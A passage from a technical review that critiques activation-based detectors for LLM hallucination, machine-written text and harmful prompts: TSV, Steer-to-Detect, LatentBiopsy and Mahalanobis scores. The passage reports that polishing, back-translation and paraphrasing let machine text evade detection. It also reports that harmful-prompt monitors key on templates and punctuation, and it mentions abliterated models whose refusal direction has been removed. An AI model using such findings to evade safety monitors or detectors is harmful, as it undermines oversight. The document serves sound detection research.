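Adding the other directions raises the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952. They can help even if they are useless without δ. For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for false answers and 0 for true ones, plus random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The class averages differ only in the first entry, so δ = (1, 0). The first entry alone separates the classes imperfectly, and the second alone is no better than guessing. But subtracting the second from the first removes the noise and separates the classes perfectly.

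Regularised logistic regression can learn this subtraction, but a vMF score with equal κ cannot, because its log-odds, as derived earlier, are κ(μ_T − μ_H)ᵀr, a projection onto the line between the centres. If the centres are class averages, this line is close to δ, so 0.834 roughly estimates what two equal-κ vMF distributions would achieve on these unsteered activations, apart from the effects of normalisation. The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 comes mostly from assuming equal spread in every direction. Discriminant analysis, which estimates the unequal spread, closes about 73% of this gap.

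### TSV against a linear classifier

Lee and colleagues also ran TSV on their data, where it scored 0.812 on TruthfulQA and 0.677 and 0.642 on the dialogue sets, while logistic regression at the best layer scored 0.940, 0.961 and 0.954. This comparison favours logistic regression because it used thousands of labelled examples and TSV was designed for answers that the model writes itself. In their tests with at most 200 labels, a method restricted to a few directions did better than logistic regression, so the similarly rigid vMF model may also have an advantage when there are few labels.

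The mean-shift result may also not apply to model-generated answers, which TSV was built for. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the δ from ready-made TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on the model's own answers, and the mean shifts in the two settings were almost perpendicular. Ready-made answers can differ in style as well as truth. *PARALLAX* (2026) gives the example of a medical benchmark for which GPT-4 wrote the answer pairs while seeing the reference answer. The difference between the paired answers therefore partly reflects how well they match the reference wording. Lee and colleagues ruled out answer length as the main cause because it gave an AUROC of at most 0.61.

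Mean shifts also differ between datasets, with an average cosine of 0.12. The shifts for two halves of TruthfulQA had a cosine of 0.85 even though the halves covered different question categories, so Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to distinct kinds of hallucination. If they are right, a single cluster would fit false answers poorly. Anudeep and Sundaresan list the restriction to one cluster per class as a limitation of vMF classifiers in general.

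Once v is fixed, TSV is a linear classifier on unit vectors, so the vMF model can only help during training, through the loss used to learn v. Park and colleagues did not compare this loss with an ordinary logistic loss. A direct test would be to train v with each loss on the same 32 answers and choose the layer for each version with the same 100 validation answers. Comparing the results with regularised logistic regression on unsteered activations, using all 132 labels, would show how much v itself contributes.

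## Steer-to-Detect, a likelihood-ratio test for machine-written text

A vector can be trained to separate human from machine writing, just as one can be trained to separate true from false answers. Steer-to-Detect (S2D), which Liang and Li presented at NeurIPS 2026, trains such a vector and then tests the null hypothesis that a person wrote the text. Liang and Li prove one bound on human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written and another on missed machine texts. Only the second bound relies on the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution.

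### From a text to a score

S2D runs a finished text through an "observer", a language model with fixed weights that need not be the model that wrote the text. In the main experiments, the observer is Llama-3.1-8B, and S2D adds the learned vector v to every token's activation at layer 11 of 32. It then averages the activations over the last quarter of the tokens and the last eight layers, and scales the result to a unit vector f with 4,096 entries. Using only the last quarter of the tokens excludes the massive activation at the start of the text, which would otherwise dominate the angles.

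Training takes 512 pairs of human and machine texts. With centres μ₀ for human and μ₁ for machine text, the modelled probability that a machine wrote the text is

q = exp(β μ₁ᵀf) / (exp(β μ₀ᵀf) + exp(β μ₁ᵀf))

Gradient descent adjusts v to raise the probability of the correct labels. The formula has the same form as the one for truthful answers, but Liang and Li present β (set to 2.5) as a tuning constant, not an estimate of κ. Each centre is a running average that gives 10% weight to the newest batch. With about 128 batches per pass through the data, the random starting directions have almost no effect on the centres by the end of the first pass.

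The final score is

s = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀf

If both classes follow vMF distributions with the same κ, the linear score s is the log-likelihood ratio divided by κ. A threshold on s then catches at least as many machine texts as any other test on f with the same false positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the vMF model is wrong, s is still usable, but another score may be better.

Using Llama-3-8B and 512 new pairs of texts, Liang and Li found that v lowered the score of human texts by 1.67 on average and raised that of machine texts by 0.39. As with the Truthfulness Separator Vector, this difference must arise in the nonlinear later layers. The vector is hard to interpret, since its cosine with the output direction of any single token is at most 0.074. The tokens whose output scores it changed most differently for the two classes included "aforementioned", "plethora" and "subsequently",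 so it may be sensitive to formal style.

### The false-positive guarantee

To set the threshold, S2D scores n human-written texts that played no part in training, and picks the lowest threshold that at most a share α of them exceed. No machine text is needed for this step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false positive rate then satisfies

|true rate − α| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) + 1/n

For 1,000 calibration texts and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square-root term is 0.043 and the last term is 0.001, so the margin is about 4.4 percentage points. With a target of 1%, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 5.4% under the guarantee. At that rate, the test would falsely flag 540 of 10,000 human essays instead of the intended 100. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,650 calibration texts.

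The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of independent scores can differ from the true one. Like the rank-based calibration described earlier, the inequality applies to any score, so the guarantee does not need the vMF model.

The inequality is also much looser than necessary because it covers every possible threshold at once, including those near the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the distribution of the true false positive rate can be calculated exactly. With 1,000 texts and a 1% target, the threshold is the 11th-highest calibration score, and the true false positive rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 1.1%. It lies between about 0.55% and 1.8% in 95% of calibration sets. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 texts are therefore enough to stay within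 one percentage point of the target.

The measured rates fit this better than they fit the 4.4-point margin. Liang and Li calibrated at 1% on a mixed set and tested on texts from four generators, with these results:

| Generator of the machine texts | False positive rate | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| PaLM | 0.8% | 92.1% |
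| Claude Instant | 1.3% | 99.9% |

With 1,000 human texts per test, these rates amount to between 8 and 13 false alarms, about the variation that chance alone would produce.

The bound assumes that future human texts come from the same source as the calibration texts. A threshold set on news summaries and film-style user reviews may not suit essays by people writing in a second language. Liang and Li extend the bound to such shifts by adding two terms. One is the share of calibration-type human texts that score within a distance ε below the threshold, and the other is 2E/ε, where E is the average distance that the shift moves f. If E is 0.01 (about 0.6 degrees) and ε is 0.1, on a scale from −2 to 2, the second term alone adds 20 percentage points. Raising ε to 1 cuts that to two points, but the first term then includes every such text that scores within 1 below the threshold. The extended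 bound is therefore useful only for tiny shifts, and a new kind of writing needs its own calibration set.

### The bound on missed machine texts

For missed detections, Liang and Li compare S2D with an ideal test that uses the true densities of f. They prove that the extra share of machine texts S2D misses shrinks as the centres converge and the calibration set grows. This result depends on the vMF model, because the proof assumes that each class follows an exact vMF distribution, always with the same κ, for every value of v that training passes through.

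The bound gives no usable number because its hidden constants include e^(2κ), which has more than 2,300 digits for the running example's κ of 2,730. The published training settings also fall slightly outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the weight on new batches, multiplied by a logarithm that grows with the number of updates, to be at most 1. With a weight of 0.1 and about 1,280 updates, the product is about 1.1 at 95% confidence. The theorem also requires the centres to start within about 14 degrees of their true positions, but the algorithm starts them in random directions, typically 90 degrees away. This second mismatch matters little in practice because the running averages correct it quickly.

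The theorem shows that S2D detects fewer machine texts when the centres track their classes poorly, or when many human scores lie near the threshold, where a small error in the score changes many decisions. An analyst still has to measure how many machine texts S2D will miss.

### Detection across generators

The main tests use DetectRL, a benchmark of academic abstracts, news summaries, stories and reviews. Liang and Li trained S2D on the output of one generator and tested it on the output of all four generators. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

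| Trained on | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama-2-70B | PaLM | Claude Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 100 | 92 | 83 |
| Llama-2-70B | 100 | 100 | 95 | 91 |
| PaLM | 100 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| Claude Instant | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |

RepreGuard, an earlier detector that also uses hidden activations, caught 81% of PaLM texts and 79% of Claude texts when trained on GPT-3.5 texts. But S2D was not always the best method. When both were trained on PaLM texts, S2D caught 95% of Claude texts, while a detector that compares each text with rewritten versions of it caught 99.9%.

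The paper also reports detection results at a false positive rate of 0.01%. With 1,000 human test texts, the smallest observable rate above zero is 0.1%, so these results are interpolations and are weak evidence.

All four generators are several years old, so Liang and Li added a second benchmark, OpAI-Bench, in which newer models revise human documents. After training on Gemini 2.5 Flash, S2D caught 93% of texts from Qwen3-8B, 81% from GPT-5.4-nano and 61% from GPT-5.4, again at a 1% false positive rate. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, a standard baseline, caught 36% of the GPT-5.4 texts. Training S2D on GPT-5.4 raised its detection rate for those texts to 81%. The test set has 302 documents, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to about three false alarms, and the percentages are rough.

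Rewriting machine-written text can hide it from detectors. In the next table, S2D and RepreGuard were trained on text from all four DetectRL generators. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back, and DIPPER is a paraphrasing model.

| Change to the machine text | S2D, AUROC | S2D, caught at 1% | RepreGuard, caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 97% | 85% |
| Polishing | 0.82 | 24% | 11% |
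| Back-translation | 0.93 | 67% | 45% |
| DIPPER | 0.99 | 85% | 74% |
| Altered characters and words | 0.96 | 91% | 85% |

S2D fails to detect polished text in three out of four cases, with an AUROC of 0.82. RepreGuard's AUROC is slightly higher, at 0.84. S2D's false-positive guarantee covers only human texts, so it doesn't limit how often polished text is missed. Detection generally improved with longer texts before levelling off. The DetectRL test texts average 267 tokens.

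### Ordinary classifiers on the same activations

To help separate the effect of steering from that of the labels, Liang and Li trained three standard classifiers on the same pooled activations of Llama-3-8B without the vector. They used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between two classes, and a small neural network (MLP). The texts came from OpAI-Bench at three levels of machine revision. Each cell gives the AUROC and the share caught at a 1% false positive rate.

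| Sentences edited | Test generator | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Small MLP | S2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 50% | same as training | 0.92, 45% | 0.91, 43% | 0.92, 50% | 0.94, 44% |
| about 50% | different | 0.87, 34% | 0.87, 33% | 0.88, 37% | 0.90, 38% |
| about 75% | same | 0.98, 84% | 0.98, 84% | 0.98, 85% | 0.99, 86% |
| about 75% | different | 0.96, 71% | 0.96, 70% | 0.95, 70% | 0.96, 71% |
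| about 100% | same | 0.99, 89% | 0.99, 90% | 0.99, 91% | 0.99, 92% |
| about 100% | different | 0.96, 79% | 0.96, 79% | 0.96, 77% | 0.97, 81% |

S2D's advantage over logistic regression is fairly consistent but small, averaging about 0.01 in AUROC and 1.7 percentage points in the share caught across the six rows. With 302 documents, the standard error is about three points for a share of 45% and nearly two for a share of 90%, so any single row is weak evidence. The classifiers also used the layers that suited S2D, whereas Lee and colleagues used the best layer for logistic regression in their study of hallucinations.

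S2D differs from these classifiers in both its added vector and its centre-based score, and Liang and Li acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. Logistic regression on the steered activations would help separate them. S2D is more like logistic regression than its name suggests, because its training loss is already a logistic loss, with weights tied to the two centres.

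Another comparison better isolates the vector's effect. Liang and Li estimated the two centres directly from unsteered activations and used them to score new texts. The scores of human and machine texts overlapped by 14.10% and 18.27% on two generators absent from training. If overlap means the shared area under two bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.98 and 0.97, and to detecting roughly 73% and 63% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. The unsteered activations would then already separate most texts, and steering would matter mainly at the strict thresholds needed to accuse someone of cheating.

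*SV-Detect* (2026) also uses directions but does not model a distribution. At each layer, it measures the cosine between the pooled activation of the text being tested and a vector that points towards machine-written text. Logistic regression, which learns from labels how much weight to give each layer, then turns these cosines into a probability. The detector adds nothing to the observer's activations.

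### The evidence for a vMF distribution

Liang and Li support the spherical model with measurements on GPT-J-6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The lengths of the pooled activations fall in a narrow range. When the activations are scaled to unit length, the distribution of their cosines to each class's centre has a single peak. The fitted κ is similar for human and machine text and stable across subject areas.

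As in Park and colleagues' length check, the similar lengths justify discarding length, but they don't justify using the vMF model. Averaging over many tokens and eight layers would make the lengths similar in any case.

A single peak in the cosines is also weak evidence of a vMF distribution, because a vector's cosine to the centre depends only on its angle from μ, not on the direction in which it deviates. For example, vectors could all lie about 60 degrees from μ while their perpendicular components point along only ten of the 4,095 available directions. Their cosines to μ can still match those of a true vMF distribution exactly, even though their spread is as unequal as in any of the Llama or Qwen measurements.

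The width of the peak is a stricter check, because under the vMF model the average cosine determines it. At d = 4,096, an average of 0.9 implies a standard deviation of 0.0022, so about 95% of texts should fall between 0.896 and 0.904. A histogram that stretched from 0.85 to 0.95 would be more than ten times too wide, even if it had a single peak. The stable κ does not show that the width is right, because κ is calculated only from the average cosine, which can be the same for a narrow peak and a wide one.

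The published scores allow a version of this check on the steered activations. In any fixed direction, a vMF distribution in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of at most 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The vector μ₁ − μ₀ has a length of at most 2, so the standard deviation of the score within a class is at most 0.031. Steering in Llama-3-8B opened an average gap of 2.06 between the classes, which is at least 66 of these standard deviations. Unless the unsteered scores were far apart in the wrong order, two such distributions would never overlap in practice and the detector would make no errors. But with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, S2D missed 7.9% of PaLM texts at its calibrated threshold. At least for some texts, real scores must be spread far more widely than a shared-κ vMF model allows.

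Part of the reason may be that neither class is a single group. The machine class mixes several generators, and text from weaker models tends to form separate clusters while text from stronger ones overlaps with human writing. Human writing may be even more varied. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, 2025) reverses the usual setup by treating machine text as the normal class and human text as the outliers, and reports an AUROC of 0.983 on the DeepFake dataset. If human text is more scattered, the two classes need different concentrations, and the likelihood ratio no longer points along μ₁ − μ₀. Liang and Li suggest mixtures of vMF distributions as a next step.

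### Dependence on the observer

S2D's largest failures come from changing the observer model. Averaged over four training sets, its AUROC was 0.996 with Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.999 or higher with Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon-7B and the small, older OPT-2.7B, but it fell to 0.765 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.685 with Mistral-7B. With Gemma, S2D detected only 19% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, and its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across the four sets. Using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma raised the average AUROC only slightly, to 0.791.

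Liang and Li rule out size, age and instruction tuning as sufficient explanations. They argue that steering amplifies differences already present in the observer's activations and works poorly where human and machine texts are strongly entangled. They recommend using a small validation set to check this overlap before steering. The advice is sensible, but their account does not explain why the texts are more entangled in Mistral than in Llama, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers.

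The steering could also be at fault. Liang and Li used the same learning rate and other training settings for every model. Their optimiser, AdamW, changes each entry of v by roughly the same amount per update whatever the size of the gradient, but the length of residual stream vectors varies greatly between models. A steering vector of a size that suits Llama might therefore be too weak in one model and disruptive in another. Layer 11, which they used throughout, may also not suit every observer, since in tests on three Llama models the best layer was 4 of 16, 12 of 32 and 40 of 80.

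Training logistic regression on Mistral's unsteered activations would distinguish these explanations. A high AUROC would mean that the activations contain the information but S2D's vector or its centres fail to use it. Low scores from both linear and nonlinear classifiers would support Liang and Li's account. The false-positive guarantee applies equally to Mistral and Llama, so a calibrated detector with a poor observer still wrongly flags only about 1% of human-written texts, but it misses most machine-written ones.

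## LatentBiopsy, which flags harmful prompts by angle

Isaac Llorente-Saguer introduced LatentBiopsy in March 2026. It fits its detector to 200 harmless prompts and no harmful ones, whereas Steer-to-Detect and the Truthfulness Separator Vector learn from labelled examples of the abnormal class. LatentBiopsy flags a new prompt if the prompt's activation lies at an unusual angle to a reference direction.

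### The angle and the score

The 200 prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. LatentBiopsy takes the last token's activation at one layer for each prompt and computes their first principal component, a unit vector w along the direction in which the activations vary most. For a new prompt with activation x, the angle is

θ = arccos(wᵀx / ‖x‖)

LatentBiopsy fits a normal distribution to the angles of the safe prompts, with mean θ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Its anomaly score is the negative logarithm of that density:

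s = (θ − θ₀)² / (2σ₀²) + constant

Like the typicality test described earlier, this score is two-sided. It ranks prompts only by how far θ is from θ₀, so the fitted width σ₀ has no effect on the AUROC.

A vMF test would instead measure the angle from the mean direction μ, which can be very different from the first principal component. For unit vectors from an exact vMF distribution, the variance along μ is smaller than the variance along any perpendicular direction, by a factor of (1 − R̄²)/(1 + R̄²), or 0.6 when R̄ is 0.5. The first principal component would then point in a random direction perpendicular to μ. Nearly every vector would lie about 90 degrees from it, so the angle would carry almost no information. LatentBiopsy depends on one component dominating the variance, which happens in the middle layers of some Qwen models but cannot happen under the vMF model.

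### Results on six small models

Llorente-Saguer tested base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" variants of two model families, Qwen3.5-0.8B (d = 1,024) and Qwen2.5-0.5B (d = 896). The base variant has had no instruction training. The abliterated variant is an instruction-tuned model with the direction that triggers refusals removed from its weights. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The table gives each group's average angle and standard deviation, and the AUROC for separating harmful prompts from new Alpaca prompts. The last column shows how the AUROC changes if the centroid, the average safe activation, replaces w.

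| Model | Safe prompts | Harmful prompts | AUROC | Change with centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 base | 66.5° ± 15.6° | 103.8° ± 1.9° | 0.964 | −0.050 |
| Qwen3.5 instruction-tuned | 67.5° ± 15.3° | 103.2° ± 1.7° | 0.950 | −0.031 |
| Qwen3.5 abliterated | 67.3° ± 15.3° | 103.2° ± 1.8° | 0.952 | −0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 104.2° ± 10.8° | 77.8° ± 1.9° | 0.959 | −0.008 |
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 101.1° ± 10.5° | 75.4° ± 2.0° | 0.942 | +0.009 |
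| Qwen2.5 abliterated | 109.1° ± 14.3° | 74.5° ± 3.0° | 0.937 | +0.004 |

Cosine to the centroid is essentially the score a single vMF distribution would give. It reaches an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 here, slightly better than LatentBiopsy in two variants and clearly worse in the three Qwen3.5 variants. Using more principal components lowers the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.063.

LatentBiopsy also separated AdvBench from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six variants. XSTest prompts are easier than ordinary instructions to distinguish from harmful prompts because they lie close to the average angle of the safe prompts.

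Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.005. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a model represents harmful intent separately from the mechanism that makes it refuse. That may be true, but the AUROC would also stay about the same if the method were detecting something unrelated to harm, such as sentence form.

### The opposite rings

Harmful prompts lie at larger angles than safe ones in Qwen3.5 but at smaller angles in Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer calls these an outer and an inner ring, does not settle what causes the reversal, and argues that it makes a two-sided score necessary.

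The apparent reversal may only reflect an arbitrary choice of sign, according to a short calculation that is not Llorente-Saguer's. Software picks the sign of a principal component arbitrarily, because if w is the direction of greatest variance, so is −w. Switching from w to −w turns every angle θ into 180° − θ. For the base version of Qwen2.5, this changes the safe average from 104 to 76 degrees (1.82 to 1.32 radians) and the harmful average from 78 to 102 degrees (1.36 to 1.78 radians). The corresponding averages in Qwen3.5 are 67 and 104 degrees (1.16 and 1.81 radians). The same switch works for the other two pairs of variants, and afterwards all six models have safe averages between 66 and 79 degrees and harmful averages between 102 and 106 degrees.

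Always choosing the sign of w that puts the average safe prompt below 90 degrees would prevent the problem, and it requires no harmful examples. In all six models, harmful prompts would then have the larger angles, and a one-sided score would detect them without flagging safe prompts with unusually small angles. If the safe angles were symmetric around their average, the one-sided score would halve the false alarms. The analyst would still need some harmful examples, or a good argument, to know that large angles are the ones to flag.

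### How narrow is the harmful group?

The harmful angles have a standard deviation of 0.030 to 0.052 radians, compared with 0.183 to 0.272 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer calls the harmful group almost degenerate and suggests that AdvBench prompts have nearly identical last-token activations because they share a sentence template.

The narrow spread is weak evidence that the activations are nearly identical, because in high dimensions even widely scattered vectors can have a narrow spread of angles. If vectors scatter equally in all directions, the standard deviation of their angle to a fixed axis is at most about 1/√d, which is 0.031 radians at d = 1,024 and 0.033 at d = 896. It is close to this limit when the vectors are only loosely clustered. Five of the six harmful groups have a spread between 0.030 and 0.035, so they could be almost as scattered as vectors can be. Nearly identical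 activations, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.99, would have a spread of about 0.003 if they scattered equally in all directions.

Llorente-Saguer also fitted the method to harmful prompts instead of safe ones, and the result supports the same conclusion. New harmful prompts looked more anomalous than safe prompts did, so the score separated the groups only after its sign was reversed. If harmful prompts formed a tight cluster, new ones should have fitted the model well. Each group seems to vary widely along its own first principal component and only a little along the other group's.

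The wide spread of the safe prompts therefore needs explaining. Some property varies widely between ordinary instructions but barely between AdvBench prompts. The reason could still be that the AdvBench prompts share a template, even if their activations differ in most other respects.

### Templates in harmful-prompt datasets

AdvBench's prompts probably share a template because of how they were made. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the dataset, says its creators wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then showed an uncensored language model five examples at a time and asked it for ten more. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that many of the resulting prompts differ only superficially.

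Final punctuation is an even simpler clue to which dataset a prompt came from. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, April 2026) reported that every AdvBench prompt in its data ended with a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts and no XSTest prompts. A classifier that used only this feature separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. The April study therefore removed final punctuation before computing any activations.

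LatentBiopsy uses the same three datasets and the last token's activation. If its prompts kept their punctuation, the last token would have been a full stop in nearly every harmful prompt and a word in nearly every safe one. That would explain why the harmful prompts' angles fall in a narrow range, why they separate perfectly from those of XSTest, and why removing the refusal direction had no effect. Running LatentBiopsy again with a full stop at the end of every prompt would test this.

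Templates also mislead detectors trained on labelled data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a support vector machine on last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using AdvBench and Alpaca. It classified 99.5% of new prompts correctly. They then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of the AdvBench prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifier recognised only 20.6% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, it recognised 96.0%.

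So wording alone was enough to trigger the classifier. Naive Bayes classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as those using activations, with more than 95% accuracy on most pairs of datasets. Performance also fell sharply on unfamiliar harmful prompts. A classifier trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval recognised 41.7% of AdvBench prompts, and one trained on ForbiddenQuestions recognised 15.2%. Wang and colleagues infer that such classifiers learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. The experiments support this conclusion about the classifiers, but they do not show that the activations lack information about harm. A classifier can fit its training data without using that information if the template already separates harmful from harmless prompts.

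### Safe-only scores on twelve models

The April study comes closest to replicating LatentBiopsy. It covers base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, and adds harmful prompts from two more datasets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The methods that need labelled data use 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

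| Score | Harmful examples used in fitting | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the first principal component | none | 0.66 | 1% |
| Angle to the safe centroid | none | 0.61 | under 1% |
| Projection onto a random direction | none | 0.64 | 3% |
| Angle to a learned direction | 100 | 0.96 | 61% |
| Projection onto the difference between class averages | 100 | 0.98 | 71% |
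| Projection onto an optimised direction | 100 | 0.98 | 80% |

The safe-only scores did about as well as a random direction. Even these low AUROCs are slightly inflated, because Llorente-Saguer reversed any safe-only or random score whose AUROC fell below 0.5, which requires labels. On the six Qwen variants, the first principal component had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.76, far below LatentBiopsy's 0.937 to 0.964.

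The April study is not an exact replication, because it took the largest value of each activation entry over all the tokens instead of using the last token, and its scores were one-sided. The lower AUROCs could come from the missing punctuation, the pooling or the scoring. The principal component separated HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca better (0.70 to 0.79 on the Qwen variants) than it separated AdvBench (0.57 to 0.65), so more varied harmful prompts did not cause its lower AUROCs. The centroid angle was worse, at 0.50 to 0.71 on the two newer datasets.

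The effect of labels is clearest in the table's two angle scores, which both measure the angle between an activation and an axis. The learned axis starts at the safe centroid, and the optimiser turns it by an average of 21 degrees to separate the two classes. That turn raises the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.96.

Angles outperformed plain projections in layers 2 to 20 of Qwen2.5, where the angle to a learned direction kept an AUROC above 0.95 while the labelled projections fell below 0.80. Dividing by length evidently removed some variation that interfered with the projections in those layers. At the layer chosen on validation data, however, the optimised projection caught more harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate than the angle did, so the angle's advantage matters mainly to an analyst who has to use a middle layer.

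### Harmless requests on the same topic

A detector could pass all these tests by recognising dangerous subjects. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) checks for this with pairs of requests on the same topic and in similar wording, only one of which asks for something harmful. For example, one request might be for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. The test adapts Llorente-Saguer's difference between class averages, which is computed from labelled prompts, rather than LatentBiopsy's score, which is based only on safe prompts. It uses five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

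The AUROC for separating AdvBench from XSTest was between 0.996 and 0.999, but it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. Schwarz set the thresholds to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts. They blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs, but at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts. A perfect score on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise intent.

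The harmful request still had the higher score in 83% to 93% of the pairs, so the activations reflected some of the difference. But scores also vary with the topic, and no single threshold suits all topics. Classifiers trained on the matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs in the three models tested this way. Text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs reached 0.865 to 0.955 across the study's four sets of pairs, so much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, can be detected from the wording alone.

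LatentBiopsy has no labelled pairs to learn from. It can distinguish two requests on the same topic only if the difference between them happens to move the activation along w. No published test seems to have measured whether such differences do.

### Layer choice and false alarms

Llorente-Saguer chose LatentBiopsy's layers using the evaluation data and acknowledges that this introduces some selection bias. The method therefore uses harmful examples to choose layers, though not to fit its axis or normal distribution. The bias is probably modest, since many layers had AUROCs above 0.90. Both model families come from Alibaba, and the models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to other models.

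Even if its reported results hold, LatentBiopsy would make a poor alarm. On equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts, it caught 90% of the harmful ones (recall), and 92.8% of its alarms were correct (precision). It must therefore have flagged about 7% of the safe prompts, a false positive rate of 0.90 × (1/0.928 − 1).

If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a set of 100,000 prompts would contain 100 harmful ones. The detector would catch 90 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. The false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct.

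A normal distribution fitted with the averages and spreads in the first table predicts that a threshold catching 90% of harmful prompts would flag only about 3% of safe ones. The implied rate of 7% suggests that safe prompts have extreme angles more often than a normal distribution predicts. Setting the threshold by rank on held-out safe prompts would give an accurate false positive rate, but it would not improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed prompts.

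WildGuard, a dedicated text classifier for safety with 7 billion parameters, caught 99.6% of the harmful prompts in the April study at a 1% false positive rate. ShieldGemma, another dedicated text classifier with 9 billion parameters, caught only 30% at that rate, although its AUROC of 0.94 is about the same as LatentBiopsy's.

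## Mahalanobis distance and other detectors on quirky language models

The usual alternatives to an angle are Mahalanobis distance, which allows for unequal spread, and neighbour scores, which compare a new vector with individual reference vectors. Like LatentBiopsy, they can work without labelled anomalies. A few studies compare several of these scores on the same vectors and find no consistent advantage for angles. The choice of score tends to matter less than the kind of anomaly.

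### Mahalanobis distance and neighbour scores

Let m be the mean of the reference set and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector x is

D(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m))

This is the length of x − m after whitening, so small deviations count heavily in directions where normal vectors hardly vary.

Suppose the reference vectors have two entries and a mean of (10, 0). The entries have standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (12, 1) and (12, −1) have the same length, and both lie 4.8 degrees from the mean vector, an ordinary angle for this set. But the Mahalanobis distance D is 1.03 for the first point and 4.47 for the second. If the reference vectors are normally distributed, about 59% of them have a larger D than (12, 1), but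 only about one in 22,000 has a larger D than (12, −1).

Dividing by length would hide this anomaly, because the point's length and its side of the centre are rare only in combination. In more than two dimensions, Mahalanobis distance can still find anomalies among unit vectors, because it responds to unusual directions perpendicular to μ, which a vMF score ignores.

Like whitening, Mahalanobis distance needs a large reference set. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) optionally keeps only the principal components that hold 95% of the variance. This makes the distance more stable but may discard useful evidence. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the change in an activation from one layer to the next and finds the clearest anomalies in low-variance dimensions. It instead divides each entry by its standard deviation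 and ignores correlations. In the example, this gives both points a distance of 1.41, so the method misses the anomaly.

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from x to the closest reference vector, or the average distance to the k closest. It suits reference sets with several clusters because it doesn't need a single centre. On unit vectors, Euclidean distance and cosine give the same nearest neighbour.

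The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the distance from x to its neighbours with the distances from those neighbours to their own neighbours. If x is 2 units from its neighbours and they are 0.5 units from theirs, the LOF is roughly 4. If they are also 2 units from theirs, the LOF is roughly 1 and x looks normal.

### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein (2025) showed in *Mahalanobis++* that dividing activations by their length can improve Mahalanobis distance for image classifiers. The standard method fits a mean for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and one covariance matrix shared by all of them. It scores a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. This method worked well for some classifiers and badly for others.

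Müller and Hein traced the failures to the lengths of the feature vectors. In about 1,000 dimensions, features that followed the assumed normal distributions would have nearly constant length within each class. In SwinV2-B, one of the failing models, lengths varied widely within and between classes. Longer vectors then tended to have larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the image was familiar. Plain black images often produce short vectors, so the detector could mistake them for familiar images.

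Mahalanobis++ divides every vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. Müller and Hein set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed. Dividing by length reduced this share from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 models and five test collections. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, a collection cleaned of familiar classes, the share fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. It fell in 41 of the 44 models, and two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already gave vectors of similar length.

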